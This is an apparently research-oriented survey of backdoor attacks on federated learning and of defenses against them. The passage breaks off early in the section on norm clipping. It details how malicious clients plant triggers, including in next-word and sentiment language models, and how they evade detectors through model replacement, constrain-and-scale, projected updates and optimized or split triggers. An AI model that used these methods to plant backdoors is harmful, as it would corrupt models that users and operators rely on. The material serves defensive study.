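# Defending federated and distributed learning against backdoors from malicious clients

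## How federated training works and where a backdoor can enter

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. A central server sends the current model to the owners' phones or computers, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns only the change in the model's parameters. The server combines these changes to update the model, then repeats the process. Google researchers introduced the method for phones in 2016. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes production systems at Google, Apple and Meta. Google's uses include next-word prediction and emoji suggestions in its mobile keyboard.

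Federated training keeps messages and photos off the server. However, the server also cannot see how a client computed the update it sends, so anyone who controls a client can directly influence the shared model. An attacker can use this access to plant a backdoor, a behaviour the attacker chooses and the model shows only on inputs containing a particular trigger.

### One round of federated averaging

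The basic algorithm is federated averaging (FedAvg), which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) set out in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Let $N$ be the number of clients and $w^t$ the parameters of the global model at the start of round $t$.

1. The server picks a random set $S_t$ of $K$ clients and sends each of them $w^t$.
2. Each chosen client $i$ starts from $w^t$ and makes one or more passes over its own data with stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the parameters a little after each small batch of examples. It ends at local parameters $w_i^t$.
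3. The client returns its update, $\Delta_i^t = w_i^t - w^t$.
4. The server adds the average update to the global model:

$$w^{t+1} = w^t + \eta \, \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i \in S_t} \Delta_i^t$$

The factor $\eta$ is the server learning rate. At $\eta = 1$ the old parameters cancel and the new global model is the average of the $K$ local models. *Adaptive Federated Optimization* (2020) uses the average update in place of a gradient, which lets the server apply more elaborate optimizers. Some papers divide the sum of updates by $N$ instead of $K$, so their $\eta$ must be $N/K$ times larger to produce the same step.

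McMahan and colleagues weighted each client by the size of its dataset. The formula above weights all clients equally, which prevents a malicious client from gaining influence by falsely claiming to have a huge dataset. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out this risk in *BackFed*, a benchmark of federated backdoor attacks and defenses.

Clients train locally for a long stretch in step 2 to save communication. On a next-word task with over 500,000 clients, McMahan and colleagues needed 35 rounds to reach an accuracy that took 820 rounds when each client computed only one gradient per round. But each update then summarises a lot of computation that nobody but the client observed.

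### Phones, organisations and uneven data

Federated training has two main forms, cross-device and cross-silo. In cross-device training, the clients are phones or similar devices. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives ten million or more as a realistic total for mobile devices, with 100 to 1,000 taking part in each round. A phone typically joins only while idle, charging and on an unmetered connection, and it may drop out partway through, so the server has limited control over which phones participate. In cross-silo training, the clients are a handful of institutions with proper computing resources. A single malicious phone among ten million is rarely selected, whereas a single malicious hospital in a consortium of five makes up 20% of the clients and may well contribute to every round.

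In both forms, the clients' data differ. People photograph different things and write in different styles, so no single client's dataset is representative of the whole. Such data are called non-IID, meaning they are not independent and identically distributed across clients. McMahan and colleagues created an extreme case by sorting MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, by digit and dividing it so that most of the 100 clients held only two digits. With the same training settings, a small image network needed 20 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on shuffled data and 229 rounds on the sorted data.

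Non-IID data make honest updates differ from each other, which matters more for defense than the slower training they cause. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) notes significant differences between the weights of individual honest models. A server that looks for outliers will therefore find many honest updates among them.

Most experiments simulate the unevenness with a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over ways of dividing a whole into shares. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019) draws each client's mix of classes from $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$, where $p$ is the overall mix of classes and $\alpha$ is the concentration parameter. A large $\alpha$ gives every client nearly the overall mix, while a small $\alpha$ gives most clients one or two dominant classes. *Heterogeneity-Guided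 Client Sampling* (2023) instead uses the distribution to split each class among the clients, which makes dataset sizes vary too.

The two recipes give different results at the same $\alpha$. With ten equally common classes, the first gives each class a parameter of $\alpha/10$, so its clients have a more uneven mix of classes. Backdoor papers also differ in the value they use, and Dao and colleagues found examples with 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Some datasets need no simulated split because they come with a natural division. FEMNIST, for example, groups handwritten characters by their 3,550 writers.

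### What a backdoor is and how to measure it

Suppose clients are training a shared model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A malicious client stamps a white patch (the trigger) on the corner of some of its training images and relabels them "bird" (the target class). If the attack works, the global model still recognises ordinary cars but classifies a car with the patch as a bird.

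Two numbers describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\left[\, f_w(x \oplus g) = y^* \mid y \neq y^* \,\right]$$

Here $f_w(x)$ is the model's prediction for input $x$, $y$ is the true class, $y^*$ is the target class, and $x \oplus g$ is the input with trigger $g$ applied. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 of them birds. The tester excludes the birds, because correctly classifying a bird would count as a success for the attacker. The tester then stamps the patch on the other 9,000 images. If the model classifies 8,100 of those as birds, the ASR is 90%.

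A trigger can be a feature of the scene, such as a purple car or a car with a racing stripe, rather than a patch added to the image. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted backdoors of this kind, which they call semantic backdoors. The attacker does not need to alter the image, so an innocent user who submits a photo of a purple car can set off the backdoor by accident.

A high attack success rate (ASR) does not by itself show that poisoning worked. Dao and colleagues tested an attack that optimizes its trigger against the model and measured an ASR of up to 60% before the attacker had poisoned anything, because the trigger could already fool an ordinary model. A high ASR is also stronger evidence of a backdoor when it is measured many rounds after malicious updates stop than while they are still arriving. Dao and colleagues therefore also report a backdoor's lifespan, the number of rounds after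 the attack for which the ASR stays above 50%.

An attacker could instead try to ruin the model by sending updates that stop it from converging or lower its overall accuracy. Sun and colleagues consider such untargeted attacks easier to detect because they reduce the model's overall performance. A backdoor is designed to preserve that performance. None of the 10,000 clean test images carries the patch, so a model with a perfect backdoor gets the same score as one without it. A naturally occurring trigger also has little effect on the score. If ten of the test images showed purple cars, getting all ten wrong would lower accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. To find the backdoor by testing, the defender would need inputs that contain the trigger, which only the attacker knows.

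Clean accuracy can still dip during an attack. When Dao and colleagues attacked ALBERT, a compact language model trained to judge the sentiment of tweets, its clean accuracy dropped by more than 3% in the first round, but they found the main task largely unaffected over the whole attack.

### What the attacker controls and knows

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker can do and what the defender can rely on. Federated backdoor papers differ on nearly all of these assumptions, so their results are hard to compare.

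Attackers differ first in how much of the client they control. An attacker who controls only the data can relabel images or add triggers, but the official training code still runs as intended. This is data poisoning, which the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in FL* (2023) classifies as a black-box attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume an attacker who owns the device, chooses the data and the training procedure, edits the finished weights before sending them, and can change tactics from round to round. In their word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, an attacker who could also scale up the update, a technique called model replacement, reached 50% backdoor accuracy with 8 compromised clients, while data poisoning alone needed 400.

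*Fake or Compromised?* (2024) estimates what it costs an attacker to control malicious clients. Starting from 3,400 honest clients, an attacker can make 5% of clients malicious by registering 179 fake ones, at an assumed $1 each, or by taking over 170 real ones for $17,000. The compromised clients did more damage. With update sizes capped, they reduced the model's accuracy by 3.03 points, compared with 1.44 for the fake clients. These figures measure general harm to the model, so they are weak evidence about backdoors, but the difference in cost suggests that open enrolment is as much of a concern as malware.

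Papers differ just as much in what they assume the attacker knows. The attacker in *BackFed* does not know which aggregation rule the server runs. Sun and colleagues assume the attacker knows the exact limit that the server places on the size of an update, and in *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) the attacker may know which defenses are running and adjust to them. An attacker who designs the attack around a known defense is called adaptive. Tests that use only uninformed attackers are weak evidence that a defense works.

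Work on defenses nearly always assumes that the server is honest, meaning that it runs the defense as specified. Work on privacy often assumes an honest-but-curious server, which Daly and colleagues define as one that follows the protocol but may try to learn about users from whatever it receives. Protecting users from such a server can involve secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates and so hides the individual updates that many defenses need to inspect. Researchers also differ on whether the server holds any clean data of its own; Dao and colleagues assume that it does not.

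### Malicious updates matter more than malicious clients

Papers usually state the attacker's strength as the percentage of clients it controls, but this is at best a proxy because a client that the server never samples contributes nothing to training.

Suppose $m$ of the $N$ clients are malicious and each round samples $K$ clients without replacement. The number of malicious clients in a round then follows a hypergeometric distribution with mean $Km/N$. In the CIFAR-10 set-up of *BackFed*, with 100 clients, 10 of them malicious and 10 sampled per round, the mean is one. About a third of rounds contain no malicious client, and about 6% contain three or more, so a defense built to tolerate two bad updates out of ten would receive more than it can tolerate roughly once every seventeen rounds.

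In a system with ten million phones that samples 1,000 per round, a single compromised phone is selected once every 10,000 rounds on average, which is longer than many training runs. An attacker needs 10,000 compromised phones, or 0.1% of the total, to average one malicious update per round. Sun and colleagues found that backdoors weakened once the malicious share fell below 1%, but that percentage does not carry over to this system because they sampled only 30 clients per round. With 30 clients, 1% means one malicious update every three or four rounds, while with 1,000 it means ten in every round.

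Experimenters handle sampling in several ways:

- In a single-shot attack the malicious clients take part in one round only, usually with scaled-up updates.
- In a fixed-frequency attack one malicious client appears every so many rounds. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) defends this as a lower-variance approximation of random sampling, valid when malicious clients are rare and at most one turns up per round.
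- In a multi-shot attack malicious clients poison over many rounds, either whenever the server happens to sample them or because the experimenter forces them into every round.

Forced participation favors the attacker most. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* points out that, in a cross-device system, it assumes the attacker has compromised enough clients to be chosen every time. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) instead counts the attacker's updates directly. In its random-rounds test on CIFAR-10, the attacker supplied 100 of the 5,000 updates sent during the attack window.

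The clearest evidence that the number of malicious updates drives the result comes from *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), which re-examined the distributed backdoor attack. In that attack, several clients each train on one piece of the trigger. Earlier work had reported that four such clients beat one client using the whole trigger, but four clients also inject four times as many malicious updates, and nobody had separated the two effects. *SoK* did so on CIFAR-10 and found that most of the supposed benefit of splitting the trigger came from sending more updates. After 100 rounds of clean training, the attack success rate (ASR) was 8.5 points higher with four attackers using pieces than with one attacker who had injected once. It was 22.8 points higher with four attackers who each used the whole trigger, and a single attacker who injected four times came within 6.1 points of those four.

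Lian and colleagues describe the attacker's budget by the number of malicious clients, the number of their updates that are aggregated, the number of poisoned samples behind those updates, the updates' total weight in the average, and the number of trigger pixels. Few papers report enough to determine all five. Of fifteen peer-reviewed papers that used the distributed attack as a baseline, eight did not state whether the malicious clients were sampled or forced into training rounds. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) had already criticized the literature on untargeted poisoning for assuming shares of compromised clients unlike any in real deployments.

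### Where a defender can step in

A malicious update passes through four places where someone could stop it or blunt it, and Dao and colleagues sort the defenses accordingly.

The earliest point at which a defense can act is local training. The server can distribute training code that hardens the model, for example by having clients search for likely triggers and train the model to ignore them. Malicious clients will not run that code, so the protection must come entirely from the honest clients' updates.

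Before aggregation, the server can compare the updates it has received and discard the suspicious ones. To do this, it needs access to individual updates and some idea of what an honest update looks like, which is hard to determine when client data are non-IID.

The server can also defend against backdoors by changing the aggregation rule. It can take the median of each parameter instead of the average, or shrink any update that exceeds a set length. The server then does not have to identify malicious clients, but the rule also affects honest clients with unusual data.

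Finally, the server can repair the aggregated model by adding noise or by pruning the neurons that carry the backdoor. Repair can work without access to individual updates, but pruning generally needs clean data. The server may also have to repeat the repair, because a federated model often keeps training after deployment, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues observe, and a malicious client can be sampled again in any later round.

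## How malicious clients plant backdoors through their updates

In the simplest attack, a malicious client trains on triggered images with the wrong label and submits its update like everyone else. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used this data poisoning as a baseline, and it worked poorly. Averaging cancelled most of the malicious update, and honest training soon erased the rest. For the attack to work, the server had to select the attacker often, and even then the backdoor formed slowly. Stronger attacks preserve more of the backdoor through averaging or make it last longer after the attacker leaves. Most also try to keep the update from looking unusual.

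### Model replacement

Model replacement, the attack that Bagdasaryan and colleagues proposed, puts a complete backdoored model in place of the global model in a single round. Suppose the attacker controls client $a$ and has trained a model $X$ that does well on ordinary inputs and also contains the backdoor. Federated averaging gives

$$w^{t+1} = w^t + \frac{\eta}{K}\Big(\Delta_a^t + \sum_{i \in S_t,\, i \neq a} \Delta_i^t\Big)$$

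The attacker wants $w^{t+1} = X$. Solving for its own update gives

$$\Delta_a^t = \frac{K}{\eta}\,(X - w^t) \;-\! \sum_{i \in S_t,\, i \neq a} \Delta_i^t$$

The attacker cannot see the honest updates in the sum, so it leaves them out and submits $\frac{K}{\eta}(X - w^t)$. The server then obtains

$$w^{t+1} = X + \frac{\eta}{K} \sum_{i \in S_t,\, i \neq a} \Delta_i^t$$

The new global model is the attacker's model plus the step the honest clients would have contributed anyway. Near convergence, that step is small because the honest updates largely cancel out.

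With $K = 10$ and $\eta = 1$, the scaling factor $K/\eta$ is 10, which cancels the division by ten. With $\eta = 0.1$, it is 100, so a small server learning rate does not stop the attack, but it does force the attacker to send a larger and more conspicuous update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues write the factor as $n/\eta$, where $n$ counts all clients, not just those in the round. Their CIFAR-10 experiment, with $n = 100$, $\eta = 1$ and ten clients per round, corresponds to $K = 10$ and $\eta = 0.1$ in the notation above, so the factor is 100 either way.

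An attacker who does not know $K$ or $\eta$ can raise the factor each round and test each new global model for the backdoor. The factor does not have to be exact. A smaller factor $\gamma$ moves the global model a fraction $\gamma\eta/K$ of the way from $w^t$ to $X$, and in the word-prediction experiments the attack success rate (ASR) was high even when that fraction was below one.

In those experiments, about 80,000 Reddit users served as clients. The backdoor had to make the model complete a chosen sentence with a chosen word, for example "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". On CIFAR-10, the backdoors made the model classify cars as birds if the cars were green, had racing stripes, or were in front of a vertically striped wall. The malicious client put 20 backdoor images into each batch of 64 and filled the rest with ordinary images, which kept the model accurate on clean data.

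After a single malicious update, the attack success rate jumped to almost 100% and then declined gradually, with no loss of clean accuracy. Data poisoning failed completely in the same one-round test. When malicious clients could take part repeatedly, an attacker who controlled 1% of the CIFAR-10 clients did as well as a data-poisoning attacker who controlled 20%. For word prediction, eight malicious clients were enough for a 50% success rate. The paper is inconsistent about how many clients data poisoning needed to reach the same rate. The introduction gives 400, while the results give 2.5% of clients, or about 2,000.

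The near-perfect success rate on images comes from a narrow test, in which only the attacker had training images with the backdoor feature and the test set was 1,000 rotated and cropped copies of three held-out photographs. If honest clients hold similar images, the attack still works, but the backdoor fades sooner. Backdoors planted in the first rounds also tended to disappear quickly, because the honest updates were still large and overwrote them, while those planted near convergence tended to last. The attacker therefore does best to wait until the honest updates cancel out, when the approximation in the derivation is also most accurate.

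Scaling the malicious weights helps the attacker less when data poisoning already works. In *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), multiplying them by 5 and by 10 raised the attack success rate only slightly and lowered the model's accuracy.

### Adding a penalty for looking unusual

An update scaled by 100 is 100 times as long as it was before scaling, so a server that can inspect individual updates has an obvious way to find it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues answered this with constrain-and-scale, which builds evasion into the attacker's training. The attacker minimises

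$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + (1 - \alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$$

The first term measures classification errors on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples. The second measures how unusual the model would look to the server's detector. For instance, if the detector compares the direction of each submitted model with that of the global model, the attacker can use $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}} = 1 - \cos(w, w^t)$. The weight $\alpha$ sets the trade-off between the two terms. At $\alpha = 1$ the attacker ignores the detector, while lower values make the model look more ordinary but weaken the backdoor somewhat.

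The attacker starts from the current global model and trains on this combined loss, gradually lowering the learning rate. It stops once the model has learned the backdoor well enough, then scales up the difference between its model and the global model and submits the result. The method assumes the attacker knows which check the server runs and can write it as a loss that gradient descent can reduce.

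If the server checks only the length of updates, a simpler variant called train-and-scale works better. The attacker trains without any penalty and then scales the update up to the longest length that the server accepts, $S$:

$$\gamma = \frac{S}{\lVert X - w^t \rVert}$$

Suppose $S = 10$, the backdoored model $X$ is at distance 0.5 from the global model, and full replacement needs a factor of 100. The attacker can scale its update by only $10/0.5 = 20$, which moves the global model a fifth of the way to $X$. Five malicious clients sending this update in the same round would move it the whole way. In the word-prediction experiments, an attacker with 5 of the 100 clients in a round reached an ASR of 50% with updates no longer than the honest ones.

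Keeping $S$ secret gives little protection. The attacker can have one client send longer and longer updates until the server bans it. The attacker can also train several models on difficult but ordinary data and measure how long honest updates get, since a server cannot reasonably reject most of those.

The choice of backdoor also affects how long the update has to be. With a scaling factor of 80, teaching the model to end "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious" took an update of length 53.3. Replacing "delicious" with the much more common "amazing" cut the length to 37.3, while instead replacing "is" with the rarer "tastes" cut it to 26.7. A rare context followed by a common word needs the shortest update, because the model has little to unlearn.

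### Backdoors on rare inputs

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) builds an attack around such rare inputs, called an edge-case backdoor. The attacker collects a set of examples $D_{\text{edge}}$ whose inputs all have low probability under the normal data distribution ($P_X(x) \leq p$ for some small $p > 0$) and gives them the target label. The definition excludes inputs with zero probability because a defender can recognise them more easily.

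One set of poisoned images consists of photographs of Southwest Airlines planes labelled as trucks. CIFAR-10 contains aeroplanes, but none in Southwest's livery. Another set consists of handwritten sevens from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records, labelled as ones. The trigger is membership in the rare group, so the attacker doesn't add a patch to the images. Honest clients seldom have such images, so their training seldom corrects the wrong label.

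Edge cases make plain data poisoning far more effective. Training on edge cases alone or on too few of them gave a weak attack, but the attacks performed well when edge cases made up more than half of the malicious dataset. When Wang and colleagues gave honest clients correctly labelled edge cases, the attack weakened on all five tasks, though it remained fairly strong when honest clients held half of them.

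An attacker who controls the training code can also keep the update short, using projected gradient descent. The attacker picks a radius $\delta$, trains as usual, and checks from time to time how far its model $w_a$ has moved from the global model. If the distance is greater than $\delta$, the attacker pulls the model back to the edge of the permitted ball:

$$w_a \leftarrow w^t + \delta\,\frac{w_a - w^t}{\lVert w_a - w^t \rVert}$$

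With $\delta$ set to the server's limit, the finished update passes a length check by construction.

The attacker can combine projection with model replacement. In the version that Sun and colleagues describe, the server accepts updates up to length $M$ and the attacker plans to scale its update by $\beta$, so it trains within a distance $M/\beta$ of the global model. With $M = 2$, $K = 10$ and $\eta = 1$, the attacker looks for a backdoored model within 0.2 of the global model, multiplies the difference by ten, and sends an update no longer than 2. The server then divides the update by ten, which moves the global model to about where the attacker trained the backdoor. An attacker who trained out to length 2 and did not scale would also move the global model by at most 0.2, but the backdoor may not work only a tenth of the way to the model it trained.

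Wang and colleagues tested these attacks on CIFAR-10 and on tweet sentiment, with one malicious update every ten rounds. The five defenses they tried were norm clipping, a small amount of noise, and three rules that replace averaging (Krum, Multi-Krum and a geometric median). With a carefully tuned radius, the projected attacks got past all five. On CIFAR-10, the data-poisoning version failed against Krum and Multi-Krum. This was because unrestricted training on edge cases produced long updates, and both rules favour updates close to the others. The data-poisoning version still got past norm clipping and the geometric median, perhaps by building up the backdoor over many rounds. They do not claim that their attacks defeat every defense.

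They also proved a link between backdoors and adversarial examples, which are inputs that a small change causes an ordinary model to misclassify. Suppose that changes of size at most $\varepsilon$ are enough to make the model give the attacker's labels on $D_{\text{edge}}$. Then the attacker can get the same result on the unchanged inputs by altering the weights $W_l$ of a single layer, and needs to alter them by no more than

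$$\lVert W_l - W_l' \rVert \leq \varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}}{\rho_l}$$

where $\rho_l$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of that layer's activations. The new weights make the layer respond to a rare input as the old weights responded to its adversarially altered copy, and leave its response to ordinary inputs unchanged. The proof needs the activations of all the examples to be linearly independent, so the layer must have at least as many neurons as there are examples. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10 that means tens of thousands. The theorem therefore shows that small backdoors exist in very wide networks, not that a malicious client can always reach one through federated training.

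### Making the backdoor outlast the attack

An attacker rarely controls which rounds it joins, and the operator may keep training for a long time before releasing the model. Two attacks are designed to make a backdoor last longer, one by choosing which parameters to change and the other by changing how the model represents images.

Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, start from the observation that most of the length of a typical honest update lies in a small share of the parameters. A backdoor stored in those parameters is soon overwritten. Their attack avoids them and adds one line to the attacker's training code:

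1. The attacker takes the global update from the previous round as a forecast of what honest clients will do next.
2. It finds the parameters with the largest changes, for example the top 1%.
3. While training on poisoned data, it sets the gradient to zero for those parameters, so that only the others carry the backdoor.

On next-word prediction with Reddit data, an ordinary backdoor took 11 rounds after the attack ended to drop below a 50% attack success rate, while the Neurotoxin backdoor stayed above 50% for 67 rounds. This lifespan increased most for triggers that honest clients often use, rising from 32 rounds to 122 when the trigger was a single common word. In a larger setting, with 100 clients per round and one malicious update in each of 150 rounds, it rose from 56 rounds to 154. The paper reports an improvement of two to five times in most cases.

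These figures apply to an attacker who can send malicious updates over many rounds. Zhang and colleagues never tested fewer than 40 malicious rounds, because the ordinary attack needed 40 to reach full success on all its triggers. The server clipped long updates in every experiment, so the attacker could not rely on scaling up its updates. The attacker also has to know the previous round's update, which is easy for a client that takes part in consecutive rounds but harder for a phone that the server samples once in thousands of rounds.

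Planting a backdoor in parameters that honest updates rarely change also has a drawback for the attacker, because a defender can easily disturb those parameters. When the server added a little random noise to every parameter, the ordinary backdoor's lifespan fell from 17 rounds to 13, and Neurotoxin's fell from 70 to 41. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the noise affected the ordinary backdoor less because it already had to withstand disturbance from honest updates. There is little independent evidence on Neurotoxin. Lian and colleagues found that their adaptation of it performed worse than a plain single attacker, though they caution that their version may fall short of the tuned original.

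In *Chameleon*, Dai and Li (2023) tested whether honest clients' images cause the model to forget a backdoor. They used model replacement to plant a backdoor that made the model classify cars in front of striped walls as birds, then removed different classes from the data of the clients that trained afterwards. The backdoor lasted much longer when they removed ordinary cars and faded faster when they removed birds. Removing any other class made little difference.

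Dai and Li explain that the model processes a car in front of a striped wall much like any other car. Every honest client that trains on cars labelled "car" therefore works against a backdoor that labels these cars "bird". Training on birds has the opposite effect because it reinforces the backdoor's label. They call the car images interferers and the bird images facilitators.

Chameleon is designed to make the features of the poisoned car images less like those of other cars and more like those of birds. The malicious client first trains the encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into a list of features, with a contrastive loss. This loss pulls together the features of images that share a label and pushes apart those of images that do not. Because the poisoned cars are labelled "bird", their features move towards those of real birds. The client then freezes the encoder and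 trains the final classifier on top of it in the usual way.

Dai and Li report that Chameleon's backdoors lasted 1.2 to 4 times as long as those of earlier attacks in tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. Chameleon's backdoors also persisted in deeper networks, where the earlier ones faded quickly. The experiments covered only image classifiers. As in the Neurotoxin experiments, the server clipped long updates, and the attacker controlled one client in each of a series of consecutive rounds. The attacker also needs ordinary images of both the original and the target class for the contrastive stage.

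### Fitting the trigger to the current model

All the attacks so far fix the trigger in advance and change the model to suit it. But every selected client receives the current global model, so an attacker can also change the trigger to suit the model. With the parameters $w^t$ held fixed, it searches for the trigger $g$ that already comes closest to working:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell\big(f_{w^t}(x \oplus g),\, y^*\big)\big]$$

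Here $\ell$ is the classification loss, and the attacker usually limits how visible $g$ is. The attacker then stamps the resulting trigger on its training images and trains the model as before. *SPA* (2025) describes such a trigger as a "natural backdoor", a weakness that the global model has before anyone poisons it. Its attack also aligns the features of triggered images with those of the target class, so that the model learns the trigger as another normal feature of that class.

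Since the global model changes every round, the trigger can go out of date. In *FTA* (2023), the attacker therefore trains a trigger generator and updates it whenever the server selects the malicious client again. The attack finishes training the generator against a frozen classifier before training the classifier on the triggered images, because alternating between generator and classifier updates made training unstable.

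Two attacks from 2023, A3FL and IBA, belong to the same family. A3FL also tests its trigger against a copy of the model that the attacker has trained to unlearn it, so that the trigger can survive later training by honest clients. IBA combines a learned trigger generator with updates to parameters that the main task seldom changes, much as Neurotoxin does. Lian and colleagues count both among the strong single-client attacks that coordinated attacks should beat, and note that papers on coordinated attacks rarely include them as baselines.

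With an optimized trigger, the poisoned update doesn't have to change the model as much, which makes it easier for the attacker to keep the update's norm small. It also makes a high ASR harder to interpret, because an optimized trigger can fool even an unpoisoned model. The attacker must also be able to add a precise pattern to the input when using the backdoor.

Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, instead use triggers that could occur in an ordinary photograph. They used an image-editing model to add black sunglasses to faces in a hair-colour classification task, and a small blue cap above stop signs. An attacker cannot optimise these triggers by gradient descent, so the malicious training has to compensate. Its loss combines five aims: classify clean images correctly, send triggered ones to the target class, keep the features of a clean image apart from those of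 its triggered copy, stay close to the global model, and avoid changing important parameters, as Neurotoxin does.

The attack had a high success rate under plain averaging and several robust aggregation rules when 10–20% of clients were malicious, and clean accuracy was close to that of honest training. That share is plausible for a small consortium but very high for a network of phones. The baseline was plain training on clean and triggered images with none of the extra terms, so the comparison tests the whole method and does not isolate the effect of the natural trigger.

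### Splitting the trigger among several clients

An attacker who controls several clients can also have them cooperate. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023) describes one option, in which each malicious client computes its own best trigger from the model. In the better-known distributed backdoor attack (DBA), published by Xie and colleagues in 2020, each malicious client trains on one piece of the trigger, and the attacker uses the whole trigger at test time.

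Xie and colleagues reported that splitting a trigger among several malicious clients was more effective, more persistent and harder to detect than having one client use the full trigger, and many later attacks built on the idea. But their comparison changed both the number of attackers and the form of the trigger at once. Lian and colleagues reviewed nineteen studies of distributed backdoors and found none that compared split and full triggers using the same attackers.

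They ran that comparison themselves. In their main set-up, the trigger consists of four short bars near the top-left corner of the image, and the attacker controls up to four of 100 clients. The researchers trained the model in four versions:

- **A:** one malicious client uses the complete trigger.
- **B:** four malicious clients all use the complete trigger.
- **C:** four malicious clients each use one bar, as in DBA.
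- **D:** four malicious clients each use two bars, with overlaps between clients.

All versions use the same client data and the same sequence of sampled clients. B and C also have the same number of malicious updates, from the same number of poisoned images. Comparing A with B therefore shows the effect of adding attackers, and comparing B with C shows the effect of splitting. The server sampled ten clients per round. Malicious clients sent poisoned updates for 200 rounds, followed by 100 rounds of clean training. In a second set-up, the malicious clients joined every round of a shorter attack. The study has 875 runs, including 510 in the main experiment, of which 20 failed to complete.

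Adding attackers raised the attack success rate (ASR) in every random seed of every configuration, with average gains of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points. The 83.4-point gain came from a test with 14 attackers; with four, the largest average gain was 64.6 points. Splitting the trigger among equally tuned attackers had effects ranging from a 16.5-point drop in ASR to an 18.5-point rise.

The comparison between versions B and C depends on tuning them equally. The researchers chose the amount of malicious local training based on version B, which left C up to 56.1 points behind on two small image networks. When each version used its own best setting, C matched or slightly beat B. The measured effect of adding attackers may also partly reflect tuning, because the researchers never retuned version A.

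Whether splitting the trigger helped or hurt the attack depended mainly on where the pieces were. The table shows the split trigger's ASR minus the complete trigger's, in percentage points, after the 100 clean rounds. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic signs.

| Dataset and network | Pieces close together | Pieces in the four corners |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −9.6 | +16.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | −16.5 | +10.0 |
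| Grayscale CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −7.0 | +18.5 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | −1.3 | +2.6 |

DBA's standard layout puts the pieces close together, so defense papers that use it have tested the weaker form of the attack. The corner layout both spreads the pieces apart and moves them into the corners, so Lian and colleagues could not tell which change makes it work. Overlapping the pieces also helped. On CIFAR-10, version D kept 10 to 14 points more ASR than C after the clean rounds and about as much as B, with half as many trigger pixels.

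Models attacked with DBA mostly learned the individual pieces of the trigger, although the attack is meant to teach them to recognise the assembled trigger. In models trained on split triggers, the best single piece achieved a median of 86% of the full trigger's ASR, compared with 19% in models trained on the complete trigger. One piece alone reached an ASR of at least 80% in 19 of 60 split-trained models, and no model needed all four pieces. A defense could in principle disable the full trigger and leave a working piece behind, but none of fifteen papers that ran DBA as a baseline tested for this.

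Splitting the trigger did not help the malicious updates get past filters. On CIFAR-10, under three defenses that select or reweight updates (Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust), the attack success rate was 9.4–27.7% with the complete trigger and only 3.0–8.8% with the split one.

The split made more difference when the researchers tried to repair the finished model, using three methods and 100 clean images held by the server. Retraining on those images did not remove the backdoors. Neither did fine-pruning, which deletes neurons that clean images rarely activate and then retrains the model. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it, weakened both the single pieces and the full trigger. The full trigger's ASR fell to between 12% and 58%, but clean accuracy dropped by 5.6 to 9.6 points.

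With the pieces in the corners, however, the split backdoor kept an ASR of 58.4% after Neural Cleanse, compared with 35.4% for the complete trigger in the same layout. This 23.0-point gap is much wider than the 7.1-point gap before the repair, and the split backdoor had the higher ASR in all five seeds. With only five seeds, though, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.0625 even when all of them agree. Lian and colleagues added the repair and corner tests after seeing their main results, and treat both as exploratory. All their experiments used patch triggers, image classification and federated averaging, so they don't show whether splitting would help with semantic triggers, with text, or with pieces that the attacker optimizes against the model.

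## Limiting each client's influence with clipping and noise

A server can limit the damage from a malicious client without identifying that client. It first applies norm clipping, which shortens every update that exceeds a set length and so removes most of what an attacker gains by scaling up an update. It then adds random noise to disturb the small changes that remain. Both steps come from differentially private training, where they hide individual contributions. Researchers have tested them as backdoor defenses both at settings strong enough to protect privacy and at much weaker settings that give no useful privacy.

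### How clipping limits an update

The server chooses a bound $M$ and replaces each update $\Delta$ with

$$\mathrm{clip}_M(\Delta) = \frac{\Delta}{\max\left(1,\ \lVert \Delta \rVert / M\right)}$$

An update no longer than $M$ passes unchanged. A longer one keeps its direction but shrinks to length $M$.

Suppose the attacker's backdoored model lies at distance 2 from the global model, the round has ten clients, and $\eta = 1$. For model replacement, the attacker multiplies its update by ten, to length 20. Clipping at $M = 3$ shortens the update to length 3, so after averaging it moves the global model 0.3 towards the attacker's model instead of 2. Scaling still helps the attacker a little, because the unscaled update would have moved the model by only 0.2.

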